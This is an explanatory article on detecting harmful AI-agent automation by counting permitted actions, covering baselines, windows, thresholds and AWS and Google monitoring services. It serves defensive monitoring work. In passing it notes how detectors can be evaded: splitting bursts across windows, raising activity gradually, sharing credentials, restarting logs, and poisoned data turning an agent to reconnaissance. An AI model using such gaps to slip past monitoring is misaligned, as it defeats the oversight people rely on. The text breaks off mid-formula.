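# Detecting harmful automation from the rate of permitted actions

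## Why checking one action at a time misses a harmful pattern

Rate-based detection finds harmful activity on a computer system by counting how often each user or program does something and raising an alarm when the count climbs far above its usual level. Security teams use it to catch harm that permission checks let through, such as when someone who is allowed to read any record in a database reads all of them. The method goes back to the 1980s, when the users were people at terminals. Companies now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as file readers, databases and web requests.

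An *authorised action* is one that the system's access rules permit the actor to take. The *actor* is whatever the detector keeps a count for: a person, an account, a credential (a password or key), an AI agent or a single session. If ten employees share one agent and the detector keeps a single count for that agent, one employee's odd behaviour can go unnoticed among the actions of the other nine.

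Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example Google gave in 2026 when it launched a monitoring service for AI agents. An inventory agent has a tool that lists items from a catalogue, and a user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the tool repeatedly, using an offset to start each new batch further down the catalogue, until the user has all of it. The calls may produce no errors and break no explicit policy. If the catalogue holds 50,000 items, copying it takes 500 calls, and a permission check that examines each call separately allows all of them for the same reason.

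Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a service in private preview, works in layers. Low-cost statistical models scan all the traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions in full and writes a verdict with an explanation. If a case needs a closer look, another layer examines the individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* says this arrangement balances coverage and cost, since having a language model read everything would be expensive. In the inventory example, the statistical layer flags the session for its call volume and repetition, and the language model identifies the jumping offsets as systematic scraping. The resulting finding has "Critical" severity and a probability of 95%, and includes recommendations such as limiting how often this user can call the listing tool.

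The finding is oddly labelled "Resource exhaustion", which Google Cloud defines as over-consumption of computing power, model tokens or bandwidth. The security team therefore sees a copied catalogue reported as something closer to a cost problem. The 95% figure comes from an example of the product's output and doesn't measure how often such verdicts are right.

The layered design depends heavily on the counting, because the language model reads only what the statistical layer flags. If that layer flags, say, 80% of harmful sessions and the language model classifies 90% of those correctly, the two together catch 72%. Improving the language model could raise that figure to 80% at most.

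Google has a different product, Agent Threat Detection, for events that look harmful on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* mentions reverse shells (connections that give someone outside control of a machine) and connections to known malicious internet addresses. A single request for 100 catalogue items doesn't justify an alarm the way a single reverse shell does.

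### What an access rule covers

An access rule sets out who may do what to which object. Sandhu and Samarati, in *Authentication, Access Control, and Intrusion Detection*, explain these rules with the access matrix, the standard model of permissions. The matrix has a row for each subject (a user, or a program running on a user's behalf) and a column for each object, such as a file or a bank account. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In their example, John owns a file and can give Alice the right to read it and Bob the right to read and write it. A component called the reference monitor intercepts every attempted access and looks up the relevant cell.

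In symbols, let M[s, o] be the set of rights in the cell for subject s and object o. A request by s to exercise right r on o goes through exactly when

r ∈ M[s, o].

This condition doesn't depend on the time or the number of earlier requests. If Alice may read the file once, she may read it ten thousand times in a morning, unless somebody edits the matrix. The condition also treats each object separately. The matrix records permission to read 40,000 customer files as 40,000 separate cells, each with a read right. It has no cell for reading all of them together, so an administrator can't use it to record a rule that nobody may hold the complete set.

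An administrator can add a quota, such as 200 listing calls an hour. A program then has to count earlier calls, and a person has to choose the limit, so a quota is a form of rate-based detection that refuses calls instead of raising an alarm.

Sandhu and Samarati state that access control alone does not secure a system. The system also needs auditing, which means recording users' requests and activities and analysing the records, partly because authorised users can misuse their privileges. When this analysis runs more or less in real time, it is usually called intrusion detection.

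Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at the research institute SRI International, worked out a general design for such analysis in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). The access matrix covers what a subject may do to an object. Denning's model adds what she called an activity profile, a statistical description of what the subject usually does to that object. An accountant, for example, might be allowed to open every invoice since 1995 but in practice open thirty a week, all of them recent.

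Denning gives the example of a legitimate database user who tries to infer data that the rules withhold from data that they allow, and so retrieves more records than usual. Suppose a payroll clerk may query salary totals but no individual salary. The total for a department of twelve people is $960,000, and the total for the eleven who joined before March is $870,000. From these two authorised queries, the clerk can work out that the person who joined in March earns $90,000.

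No sensible limit on the number of queries would catch those two. But to work out the pay of all 400 people in the company from totals alone, the clerk needs at least 400 queries, because there are 400 unknowns and each total supplies one equation. Counting queries can detect one clerk making 400 payroll queries in an afternoon. Denning's basic hypothesis was that security violations involve abnormal use of the system, and that the abnormality appears in the system's records. She also specified what to measure and which statistical models to judge it by.

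### Why theft and mapping need repetition

Exfiltration is copying data out of the place where it is supposed to stay. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) uses a United States government standard's definition, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". "Unauthorized" describes the transfer, and the reads that supply the data may all be authorised, as they are in the catalogue example.

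*Reconnaissance* is exploring a system to learn what it contains and where it is weak. Listing a folder, checking which machines respond on a network, or looking up which accounts have administrator rights can each be reconnaissance, depending on the purpose. Reconnaissance often comes just before exfiltration, since a thief has to find the data first. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, publishes a public catalogue of attack techniques called ATT&CK, which links the two in its entry for "Automated Collection". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1119 Automated Collection Mappings* reproduces the entry, which describes how intruders in cloud systems may gather data with the provider's own programming interfaces, command-line tools and data pipelines, and may use file and storage discovery to work out what to take.

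Scraping a catalogue and mapping a network both take many permitted actions because each action reveals so little. A competitor who copies one catalogue entry learns the price of a bolt, but one who copies all 50,000, with stock levels, learns most of what the company sells and where it is running short. Similarly, one lookup shows that a server exists, while five thousand produce a map of the network. Because the harm grows with the number of actions, a count of them can serve as a proxy for the harm.

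Harm doesn't always require repetition. Reading a single file can expose every password, and a single export command can copy a whole table. A detector that counts actions will miss both cases because each involves only one action.

Intruders have a good reason to use permitted actions, because doing so makes them look like ordinary users. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top 15 Techniques*, a review of the attack techniques that appear most often in the centre's data, found that a majority of the fifteen abuse legitimate system tools. Preventing such abuse is sometimes difficult. MITRE's *Mitigation Limited or Not Effective* (2020) lists techniques used against industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery. One is monitoring the state of the physical process, which MITRE says preventive controls cannot easily stop because it abuses features of the system.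 Operators need to read the state of the plant, so that function can't be removed.

A person who pages through 500 screens by hand, spending half a minute on each, needs a little over four hours, gets bored, and may be noticed by a colleague. A script that makes one call a second finishes in eight minutes and twenty seconds. People who could write scripts have had this advantage for decades. With an AI agent, users don't have to write anything and can just keep asking for the next hundred items.

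Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's incident-response firm, describes attackers shifting during 2026 from asking chatbots for advice to handing operational tasks to AI, with decisions made at machine speed. It also warns that one poisoned data source can turn a company's own trusted agent into a channel for internal reconnaissance. The agent would still have valid permissions and a legitimate job, and its owner might not know that anything had changed.

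### Windows and bursts

A detector counts actions over a stretch of time called a *window*, such as ten minutes, an hour or a day. Some detectors cut time into fixed blocks, while others slide the window forward continuously. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* lists profiling over a sliding window among the methods of a detector that works from logs. The difference matters when activity straddles a boundary. If an actor makes 300 calls at a steady pace between 9:55 and 10:05, fixed hourly blocks split them into 150 and 150, while a sliding hour will at some point contain all 300.

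A *burst* is a short period in which actions come much faster than the baseline, the actor's normal level of activity. Whether a burst stands out depends heavily on the window over which actions are counted. Suppose the agent in the catalogue example usually makes 2,000 calls a day, spread evenly, although real traffic is uneven. Over a full day, the 500 copying calls raise the count to 2,500, an increase of a quarter, and many ordinary Mondays would show a larger increase. Over ten minutes, the usual count is about 14, and 500 extra calls bring the total to roughly 37 times that.

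### A high rate is evidence, not proof

A backup program, a server migration and a thief with a stolen password might each read 40,000 files in an hour. A detector that measures only the rate of reads can't distinguish between them. Identifying the theft requires knowing where the data went, whether anyone had scheduled the job, and whether copying files is part of this actor's work.

Faulty software produces bursts too. Google Cloud's service looks for failures such as infinite loops and repeated retries. An agent stuck in a loop might request the same 100 catalogue items 500 times. It would make as many calls as an agent copying the whole catalogue, but the user would end up with only 100 items.

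Google's example is labelled "Critical", but the published account does not establish that the user meant any harm. An employee preparing the annual stocktake could make the same request and set off the same calls. The language model can correctly describe the pattern as a systematic copy of the catalogue without having any information about whether the employee's manager asked for it.

Most alarms can turn out to be harmless, even when a detector has much more context than a count provides. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the data company Snowflake tested a detector that reads whole agent sessions. Reviewers confirmed 561 of the 610 flagged sessions as authorised work and 21 as real detections. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate, and reviewing the alarms that aren't real detections is a large part of the work that rate-based detection requires.

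### The parts of a detector

A rate-based detector has five parts, and data passes through them in this order:

1. Log: a record of each action, with the actor, the object and the time.
2. Count: the number of actions by one actor in one window.
3. Baseline: the normal level for that actor, which the detector estimates from past windows or from similar actors.
4. Threshold: the limit above which the detector raises an alarm, such as three times the baseline.
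5. Response: whatever people or software do next, from a message to an analyst to the withdrawal of the actor's credentials.

A fault early in the chain undermines every later step. Sandhu and Samarati point out that audit records depend on good authentication, without which nobody can reliably attribute an action to a user, and on good access control, without which an attacker can alter the records. For the later steps, *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, AWS's guidance for companies that run AI agents on its cloud, warns against switching on detection before establishing a baseline, which leads to floods of false alarms or to missed attacks. It also warns against relying only on people to respond, since an agent can carry on for hours before anyone reads the alarm.

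## What is counted and how normal activity is measured

A detector can count only what the log contains. *TraceAegis* (2025), a design for detecting abnormal behaviour in AI agents, uses a log from the network gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through. There, a company that deploys an agent can record each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, even though it often can't see the agent's full prompts or reasoning.

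The invented log below is of this kind. It records what an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders did from 10:00 to 10:10 a.m.

| Time | Tool | Object | Records returned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Find customer | Customer 4417 | 1 | OK |
| 10:02:11 | List orders | Customer 4417 | 6 | OK |
| 10:02:19 | Read order | Order 90312 | 1 | OK |
| 10:02:27 | Read order | Order 90355 | 0 | Failed: no such order |
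| 10:02:35 | Read order | Order 90335 | 1 | OK |
| 10:06:50 | Find customer | Customer 2086 | 1 | OK |
| 10:06:58 | List orders | Customer 2086 | 3 | OK |
| 10:07:04 | Read order | Order 88127 | 1 | OK |
| 10:07:13 | Read order | Order 88127 | 1 | OK |
| 10:07:20 | Read order | Order 88140 | 1 | OK |

The agent made ten calls. Its *fan-out*, the number of different objects it touched, was seven, because it used customer 4417, customer 2086 and order 88127 twice each. Fan-out includes failed guesses, such as order 90355, which doesn't exist, because someone exploring a system makes a lot of them. The tools returned 16 records in total, and one of the ten calls failed.

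The time between calls is harder to summarize in one number. The nine gaps average 35 seconds, but none is close to that. The median gap is about eight seconds, and midway through the log the agent waited over four minutes for the next customer.

Real agents also alternate between bursts of activity and pauses. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million requests to language models over two weeks on a large platform for general-purpose agents. When an agent was working through tool calls on its own, the median time from the start of one request to the start of the next was 8.3 seconds. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, studied 35,037 coding-agent sessions from one day and found that the median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. Most of the pauses lasted between one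 and ten minutes. An agent that makes 120 calls in an hour-long session but works for only twelve minutes of it averages two calls a minute over the whole session and ten a minute while working.

Denning named most of these numbers in her 1987 model. An *event counter* is the number of log records with some property in a given period, such as failed passwords in a minute. The ten calls and the one failure are both event counters. An *interval timer* is the time between two related events, like the gaps above. A *resource measure* is the quantity of something that an action uses in a period, such as pages printed in a day. The closest example in the log is the 16 records, though a detector could use bytes instead if some records are much bigger than others. Fan-out is an event counter that counts only the first time the agent touches each object in the window, so the detector has to keep a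 list of every object touched so far in that window.

A failure rate is usually more informative than a count of failures. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents manage a changing load of tasks, recorded a median of 2 failed tool results per trial for the model Claude Opus and 8 for GLM. But GLM took over four times as many steps, and both models failed at a similar rate, about 2–3% per step.

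### What copying and mapping do to the numbers

Suppose the company has 12,000 customers. The next table compares the ten minutes above with two harmful uses of the same agent. In one, a user makes it copy the customer table, 100 customers at a time. In the other, a user makes it guess 300 internal server names, 60 of which match real servers.

| Measure over ten minutes | Ordinary work | Copying the customer table | Mapping the servers |
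|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10 | 120 | 300 |
| Fan-out | 7 | 12,000 customers | 300 server names |
| Records returned | 16 | 12,000 | 60 |
| Share of customer table read | 0.02% | 100% | 0% |
| Failed calls | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Median gap | 8 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

The clearest sign of exfiltration is volume, the number of records the tools return. A thief who asks for 1,000 customers at a time can get 12,000 records in 12 calls, hardly more calls than ordinary work takes. Volume should be compared with the size of the table, since 12,000 records are this company's whole table but only a thousandth of a table with 12 million. To calculate that share, the detector should count each customer once, however many times the agent reads their record.

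In reconnaissance, the fan-out rises even when the volume stays small. The share of failed lookups rises with it, because someone who doesn't know the system has to guess.

Fan-out also rises during copying if the log identifies individual customers. If the log contains only the table's name, the agent appears to have touched one object 120 times, and the theft has a lower fan-out than the ordinary work. General-purpose tools cause the same problem. In one part of *AOS-Bench*, the model DeepSeek made 84% of its calls to the shell, a tool that runs typed commands. One shell command can read a thousand files, but a gateway would log it as a single call. Counting at the file server or the database avoids this problem.

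Fan-out also helps to separate harmless repetition from systematic copying. Chang and colleagues found that in a day's traffic from an office assistant, 24% of the web addresses were fetched more than once, and these accounted for 64% of the 4,389 page fetches. The assistant's fan-out was therefore roughly 2,100 different addresses, less than half the number of fetches. An agent that copied a catalogue by downloading 4,389 different pages would have a fan-out of 4,389.

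Failures are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because harmless agents can fail often. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) lists the tool with the highest failure rate for each of four model variants running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On one benchmark, these tools failed in 16.6% to 95.4% of calls, and the highest rate came from a file-editing tool that one model called 2,757 times. A detector should therefore count failed lookups separately from failed edits. Most of the agents also started by reading and exploring, and wrote and ran things later, so the first few minutes of a harmless coding job can look a lot like reconnaissance.

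### Choosing the actor

A log may record the person who gave the instruction, the credential, the agent and the session, and actions can be counted by any of these. Counting by person can catch an employee who divides a theft among three agents, while counting by agent can catch an agent that starts misbehaving for all its users, perhaps because someone has tampered with its instructions. However, the database often receives only a credential, so it can't count by anything else.

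Suppose four agents share one credential. Three of them make 1,000 calls an hour each, and the fourth makes 50. If the fourth jumps to 550, it makes eleven times its usual number of calls, but the total for the credential rises by just 16%, from 3,050 to 3,550. Even if the detector raises an alarm, the security team can't tell from the credential which agent to stop, and withdrawing the credential stops all four.

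Sharing a credential also distorts fan-out. If four agents share one credential and each normally reads its own 100 files, the credential's normal fan-out is 400. If one agent starts to read the other three agents' files as well, its own fan-out quadruples, but the credential's total stays at 400.

Counting by session separates users who share an agent, but most sessions are too short to show what is normal for them. Zheng and colleagues found a median of two requests per session, though one session in a hundred had 250 or more. A detector therefore has to compare a short session with other sessions. If the log gives each sub-agent its own session, the detector also has to link those sessions to the parent session, or one piece of work will look like several smaller ones. On a workload of 30 tasks in *AOS-Bench*, Opus handed work to sub-agents 20 times and DeepSeek never did.

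A company can keep several of these counts at once, but each extra count takes up storage and adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Fixed and sliding windows

Fixed windows can split a burst in two, so a burst of almost twice the alarm limit can pass without an alarm. In the log above, the five-minute blocks that start at 10:00 and 10:05 contain five calls each, but a five-minute window that starts at 10:02:05 contains eight.

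A window that slides continuously avoids the problem, but the detector has to store the time of every call. An approximation that needs less storage is to count calls in small blocks and add up the counts. For a one-hour window, the detector sums twelve five-minute blocks, and every five minutes it adds the newest block and drops the oldest. If the window has length W and moves forward in steps of s, any burst no longer than W − s falls inside at least one window, so a one-hour window that moves in five-minute steps captures every burst of up to 55 minutes whole.

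An option in AWS's logging service summarises the log in five-minute blocks, which a customer can organise by type of request, by resource or by user. Adding up twelve blocks gives the number of calls in an hour, but not the fan-out (the number of different objects touched), because the same object may be counted in several blocks. If an agent touched 50 files in each block, it may have touched anywhere from 50 to 600 different files in the hour. To calculate the fan-out, the detector needs the names of the files.

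When windows overlap, a single burst can push a dozen of them over the limit, so the detector should merge these into one alarm. It should also use the same kind of window for the baseline and the current count. The busiest hour found by a sliding window is at least as busy as the day's busiest clock hour, and usually busier, so comparing a sliding maximum with a history of clock hours makes ordinary activity look unusual.

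### From past counts to a baseline

The simplest baseline is the plain average of past windows. Suppose that a support agent made the following numbers of calls in its last seven working hours:

52, 48, 50, 55, 47, 400, 48

The average is 100, although the agent never made close to 100 calls in any hour. The median, which is the middle value after sorting, is 50. If the detector raises an alarm at three times the baseline, the limit is 300 calls using the average and 150 using the median. Suppose the 400 calls were an unnoticed theft. A second theft of 250 calls would stay under the limit based on the average but exceed the one based on the median.

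The median works poorly for rare actions. If an account deletes files on one day a month, its median number of daily deletions is zero. A threshold of three times the median is then also zero, so every deletion raises an alarm. Leaving out the days without deletions doesn't help, because then an action that happens once a month looks like one that happens every day. For rare actions, an average over a long period or a fixed minimum works better.

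Both the average and the median treat last month's windows like yesterday's. A weighted average can favour recent windows instead. The usual formula is

B(t) = α · x(t) + (1 − α) · B(t − 1),

where x(t) is the count in the latest window, B(t − 1) is the baseline before it, B(t) is the new baseline, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A window that lies k steps back has a weight of α(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.2, the last three windows carry about half of the total weight.

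Suppose the baseline is 50 and a window with 400 calls arrives. The new baseline is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 50 = 120. The baseline then takes twelve ordinary windows of 50 calls to return to within five of its old value. The detector should compare the count with the old baseline before updating it, because the burst is eight times the old baseline but only 3.3 times the new one, which already includes the burst.

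The weighted average adapts quickly to legitimate change. If an agent's workload doubles from 50 to 100 calls an hour for good reasons, the weighted baseline reaches about 95 after ten windows. A plain average over the last 30 windows has only reached 67 by then. A median over the same 30 is still at 50, and it jumps to 100 once more than half of the windows are new. However, because the weighted average adapts quickly, an actor can pull the baseline up by raising its activity gradually.

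### Hours, weekdays and similar actors

Many actors have no single normal level of activity because their work varies with the time of day. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. Suppose an agent follows the same pattern, making 1,000 calls an hour during twelve daytime hours and 176 an hour at night, for an average of 588. If a thief uses it to make 1,000 calls in an hour at 3 a.m., that is 1.7 times the overall average but 5.7 times the night-time level.

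Using a separate baseline for each hour of the week solves this, but leaves little data for each one. A week has 168 hours, so four weeks of data give each baseline only four observations. Grouping the weekdays together and the weekend days together reduces the number of baselines to 48. Over the same four weeks, each weekday baseline then has 20 observations and each weekend baseline has 8.

Agents that run on a schedule may not need this. In the same trace, tasks that people started followed the working day, while automatic tasks were spread more evenly around the clock. Of the recurring automatic tasks, 88.3% belonged to groups that typically ran at intervals of half an hour or less. A task that runs every half-hour provides 48 observations a day. For a task this regular, the time between runs may be more useful than the count, because an extra run at an unusual time stands out even if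 the daily total hardly changes.

A new actor has no history, so the detector has to borrow one from similar actors. One simple method mixes the two:

B = (n · own average + k · peer average) / (n + k),

where n is the number of windows in the actor's own history and k says how many windows the peers' figure should count for. If a new agent has averaged 90 calls a day over three days, similar agents average 50, and k is 7, the baseline is (3 × 90 + 7 × 50) / 10 = 62. After 28 days at 90 calls, it would be 82. The borrowed figure loses influence as the agent's own record grows.

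How unusual a task's request count looks depends a good deal on the peers it is compared with. In Zheng and colleagues' data, tasks started by people and tasks started automatically both had a median of two requests, but the 99th percentile was 39 requests for people's tasks and 16 for automatic ones. An automatic task with 35 requests would look unremarkable among people's tasks, even though it would be at more than twice the 99th percentile for automatic tasks.

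Peers can also differ widely from each other. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published records of 43 developers' everyday work with coding agents in *TraceLab*. The sessions had a median of 25 tool calls and an average of 101, and one in a hundred had 1,438 or more. If a detector took 25 calls as normal for a new session, ordinary programming work would regularly reach more than fifty times that baseline.

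AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements before relying on an agent's baseline. It suggests updating the baseline over weekly windows while developers are still changing the agent, and over a month or longer once the agent is stable. If nobody updates a baseline after deployment, every day will eventually look abnormal. If someone is already copying data while the detector learns, the copying becomes part of the baseline, and collecting more data can't fix this. A fixed limit based on what the agent's job requires gives some protection during those weeks.

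### AWS CloudTrail Insights

CloudTrail is AWS's log of the requests that people and programs send to its cloud services. An optional feature called Insights looks for unusual rates in this log. For each type of request, such as starting a server, it compares the number of requests per minute with a baseline for one account in one Region (a geographical cluster of data centres). It separately measures requests that return errors.

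AWS's *Viewing Insights events for trails with the console* explains the numbers a customer sees after an alarm. The "baseline average" is the average of daily baselines over roughly the seven days before the unusual activity. The "Insight average" is the rate that set off the alarm, typically the rate in the first unusual minute. The "rate change" is the Insight average as a percentage of the baseline average. AWS calls it a difference, but its example shows a rise from 1.0 to 3.0 errors as 300%, where the difference would be 200%.

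Ratios become very large when the baseline is small. A sample record in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* concerns a request that programs send when adding or removing servers automatically. The baseline is 0.0000882145 calls a minute over 11,336 minutes, or one call in almost eight days. The unusual activity is 0.6 calls a minute for five minutes, or three calls. That rate is about 6,800 times the baseline, but the three calls came through AWS's own tool for releasing software, one from each of three roles, so an ordinary software release could easily have produced them. An analyst who saw the ratio without the counts would be misled.

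According to AWS's *Costs for Insights events*, when a customer switches Insights on for an existing log, CloudTrail analyses the past 28 days to establish a baseline, then recalculates it every day from the most recent 28 days. This differs from the seven-day average, most likely because the detector uses 28 days of history but shows the customer an average over the last seven. The sample record fits that reading, since its figure is a plain average over about eight days. Even 28 days is too short for some work, such as a job that runs on the last day of each month, because in most months the previous run was 30 or 31 days earlier.

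AWS classifies requests as management events, which configure an account, or data events, which act on its contents, for example by reading a stored file. Insights originally covered only management events. AWS (2025) extended it to data events on 20 November and gave a surge in deletions of stored files as an example of what it can detect.

For management events, the call rate includes only write requests, which change something. It leaves out read requests, such as listing an account's users and servers, although an intruder would use these to map the account. Failed listing requests do count towards the error rate. Read requests can make up most of the traffic. In one billing example on the costs page, they are 270,000 of 300,000 management events.

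AWS's pages contradict each other about which data events count towards the call rate. The launch post says that only writes count, but the costs page says that AWS charges for analysing both reads and writes for the call rate, and AWS's *Working with CloudTrail Insights* (2025) defines the rate without restricting it to writes. Downloading a stored file is a read, so if only writes count, the call rate can't reveal someone downloading thousands of files. A customer who wants Insights to detect this should first test it with a harmless mass download.

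Insights is also limited because it treats the whole account as one actor, counting its calls together and only afterwards listing up to five of the identities that contributed most. If an account normally makes 10,000 calls of some type a minute and one credential goes from 1 call to 100, the total rises by about 1%. For a customer who wants a baseline for each person or agent, the five-minute summaries by user described above are a better starting point.

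AWS's *Delivery of Insights events* says the first alarms can take up to 36 hours to arrive after a customer turns on CloudTrail Insights for a trail, CloudTrail's standard type of log. The same delay can follow when someone stops and restarts the trail, so an intruder with permission to do that could operate for that long without rate alarms.

### Do AI agents have a stable normal?

TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* argues that detectors designed for human users don't suit agents. The author works for Exabeam, a security company that sells behavioural monitoring. Employees mostly keep regular hours, but an agent may legitimately be active at 3 a.m. and call dozens of services within seconds. The article concludes that each agent should be compared with its own usual behaviour.

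Automatic tasks do run around the clock, which supports the point about hours, but the measurements give less support to the idea that autonomy in itself means high volume. In the trace of Zheng and colleagues, automatic tasks were lighter than those started by people. The busiest 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1% of all requests, and four-fifths of those requests came from sessions in which people had started every task.

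Automatic tasks were also more uniform. Of these, 99.8% consisted of a single request or a simple chain, compared with 89.5% of the tasks that people started. If an agent reconciles the same invoices every half-hour, its count, fan-out and timing hardly change, so a detector could use a tighter baseline for it than for any employee.

A general coding agent is at the other extreme. In the records of Zhu and colleagues, the median user request led to 2 tool calls, while one request in a hundred led to 113 or more. The same agent may correct a typo for one request and reorganise an entire program for the next. Its average over the past week reflects what its users asked for then and is a poor guide to what they'll ask for next. A baseline for each kind of task would be more useful, if the company can tell the tasks apart.

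AWS recommends different measures for different types of agent. For a customer-support agent, it suggests the volume of outgoing email and the number of retrievals that cross from one customer to another. For a coding agent, it suggests the commands executed and how often the agent commits code, and for a data-analysis agent, the number of queries and of joins between tables. AWS warns that generic thresholds lead to false alarms or missed detections.

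These suggestions tie the count to the harm. During a conversation with one customer, a support agent has good reason to read that customer's file ten times, but much less reason to read ten customers' files. In the log at the start of this section, the agent opened two customers' files in ten minutes. If it opened both during the same conversation, that would deserve more attention than the total of ten calls. A coding agent's ordinary work varies so much that interpreting a count of its commands, which AWS suggests, still requires some knowledge of the task.

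An agent's normal level of activity can change when the company replaces its model, even if its tasks stay the same. The two models in *AOS-Bench* with similar error rates took a median of 72 and 320 steps on the same benchmark. Switching from the first to the second could immediately raise activity by a factor of 4.4, enough to exceed a limit of three times the baseline even if the agent did nothing harmful.

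Usage can also shift without a new model. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users' growing trust in the tool may be one reason. The Decoder reported that the median stayed at around 45 seconds. A detector that tracked only the median would have registered almost no change, even though the longest harmless sessions nearly doubled in length.

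A change in record-keeping can look like a change in activity. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of session records from the coding agent that GitHub runs in the cloud, contains 54,299 sessions from 24 November to 8 December 2025. Of these, 35,080 were requests for code review, which are rare in the rest of the data. GitHub probably logged review requests as agent sessions for a short time. Without them, the daily average for the period falls from about 3,600 to about 1,300.

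A baseline is therefore easier to trust when the security team keeps a dated list of changes to the model, the tools and the logging alongside it. AWS similarly recommends that teams compare the times of anomalies with the times of new deployments. After a large change, the team may have to start a new learning period, because the old windows only show how the agent behaved before the change.

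## How the alarm threshold is set

If a support agent usually makes 20 calls an hour but makes 45 in the latest hour, the detector's threshold determines whether it raises an alarm. Most thresholds follow one of four rules. In the table, x is the count in the latest window, b is the baseline, μ is the mean of past counts, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean.

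| Rule | Raise an alarm when | What the team chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | x ≥ L | The limit L |
| Multiple of the baseline | x ≥ m · b | The multiplier m |
| Mean plus standard deviations | x ≥ μ + d · σ | The number d |
| Percentile | x > Q(p), where a share p of normal counts are at or below Q(p) | The share p |

A fixed limit needs no history, so it works from an actor's first hour. Denning gave the example of more than ten failed passwords within a short period. *Microsoft 365 Mass download by a single user* (Songer, 2021), a rule for Elastic's security software, picks up reports of one user making more than 50 downloads within a minute. The rule's entry for known false alarms reads "Unknown", but a photographer who downloads a folder of 200 pictures would exceed the limit. The rule can also miss theft, since a thief who sets a script to 40 downloads a minute could take 2,400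 files an hour without an alarm.

A multiplier threshold raises an alarm when an actor's count reaches m times its usual level. With m = 3, an agent that usually makes 20 calls an hour can make 59 without an alarm, and one that usually makes 500 can make 1,499. The rule is easy to explain and needs only one stored number per actor, but it doesn't account for how much an actor's count normally varies, which causes most of its problems.

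### Mean plus standard deviations

Denning's rule takes the variation into account. The detector keeps three running totals for each actor (the number of windows, the sum of the counts and the sum of their squares), calculates μ and σ from them, and flags a count that lies more than d standard deviations from the mean. To say how often harmless activity would do this, Denning used Chebyshev's inequality:

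P(|X − μ| ≥ d · σ) ≤ 1/d².

With d = 4, the probability is at most 1/16, or 0.0625. The bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so Denning had to assume only that the mean and standard deviation of a user's activity were known and constant. A detector that flags only high counts can use a slightly tighter bound, 1/(1 + d²), which is about 0.059 at d = 4.

This is a weak guarantee. If 6.25% of hours raised an alarm, each actor would produce an average of one and a half alarms a day. The true rate is usually much lower, but the inequality gives only an upper bound. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1% using Chebyshev's inequality alone, a team would need to set d to about 32. An agent with a mean of 20 calls an hour and a standard deviation of 15 could then make nearly 500 calls in an hour without raising an alarm.

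If the counts follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probabilities are far smaller: about 0.13% for exceeding the mean by three standard deviations and 0.003% for four. Factories have long used such limits on control charts to detect when a machine drifts. *Threshold Verification Technique for Network Intrusion Detection System* (2009) used the same method to check a fixed limit on network traffic, counting traffic as abnormal when a single point fell more than three standard deviations from the mean. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, offers alerts that fire when a signal moves a chosen number of standard deviations from its baseline.

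But the small probabilities apply only if the counts are roughly normally distributed, as *The Value of Summary Statistics for Anomaly Detection in Temporally-Evolving Networks* (2019) points out in discussing how to choose such limits. Counts of rare actions usually aren't, because they can't fall below zero and so their distribution has a long tail of high values.

An old burst in the history distorts the standard deviation even more than the mean. The seven hourly counts in the previous section were 52, 48, 50, 55, 47, 400 and 48. Their mean is 100 and their standard deviation is 132, so with d = 4 the limit is 629 calls. Without the 400, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 3, and the limit is 62.

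One remedy is to estimate the spread from the moving range, which is the difference between each count and the one before it. The median of the six differences here is 6.5 calls, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 if the counts are roughly normal. With the median count of 50, this gives a limit of 77, even though the burst is still in the history.

### Percentiles

To set a percentile limit, the team first chooses the false alarm rate it will accept. If it accepts false alarms on one in a hundred harmless windows, it sets the limit at the 99th percentile of normal counts.

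The file-storage company Egnyte lets customers flag days on which a user deletes more files than on 90%, 95% or 99% of that user's days, according to its *Unusual Access*. In its example, the user deletes between 5 and 80 files a day, and the three limits are about 64, 71 and 78 files. Even if this user's habits never change, their deletions will exceed the lowest limit on about one day in ten.

Estimating an extreme percentile takes a lot of data. Egnyte's detector waits for 60 days of a user's history. On average, less than one day in 60 exceeds the true 99th percentile, so an estimate taken directly from that history is essentially the user's activity on their busiest day. Hourly windows give more observations, but four weeks contain only 672 hours, too few to estimate a limit that harmless activity exceeds once in a thousand hours.

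Alternatively, a detector can fit a curve to the past data and read the percentile from the curve. *Adaptive NAD* (2024) describes a detector for network traffic that does this with anomaly scores instead of counts. It assumes that the scores of normal traffic follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal one. If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the limit at percentile p is

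T = exp(μ + σ · Φ⁻¹(p)),

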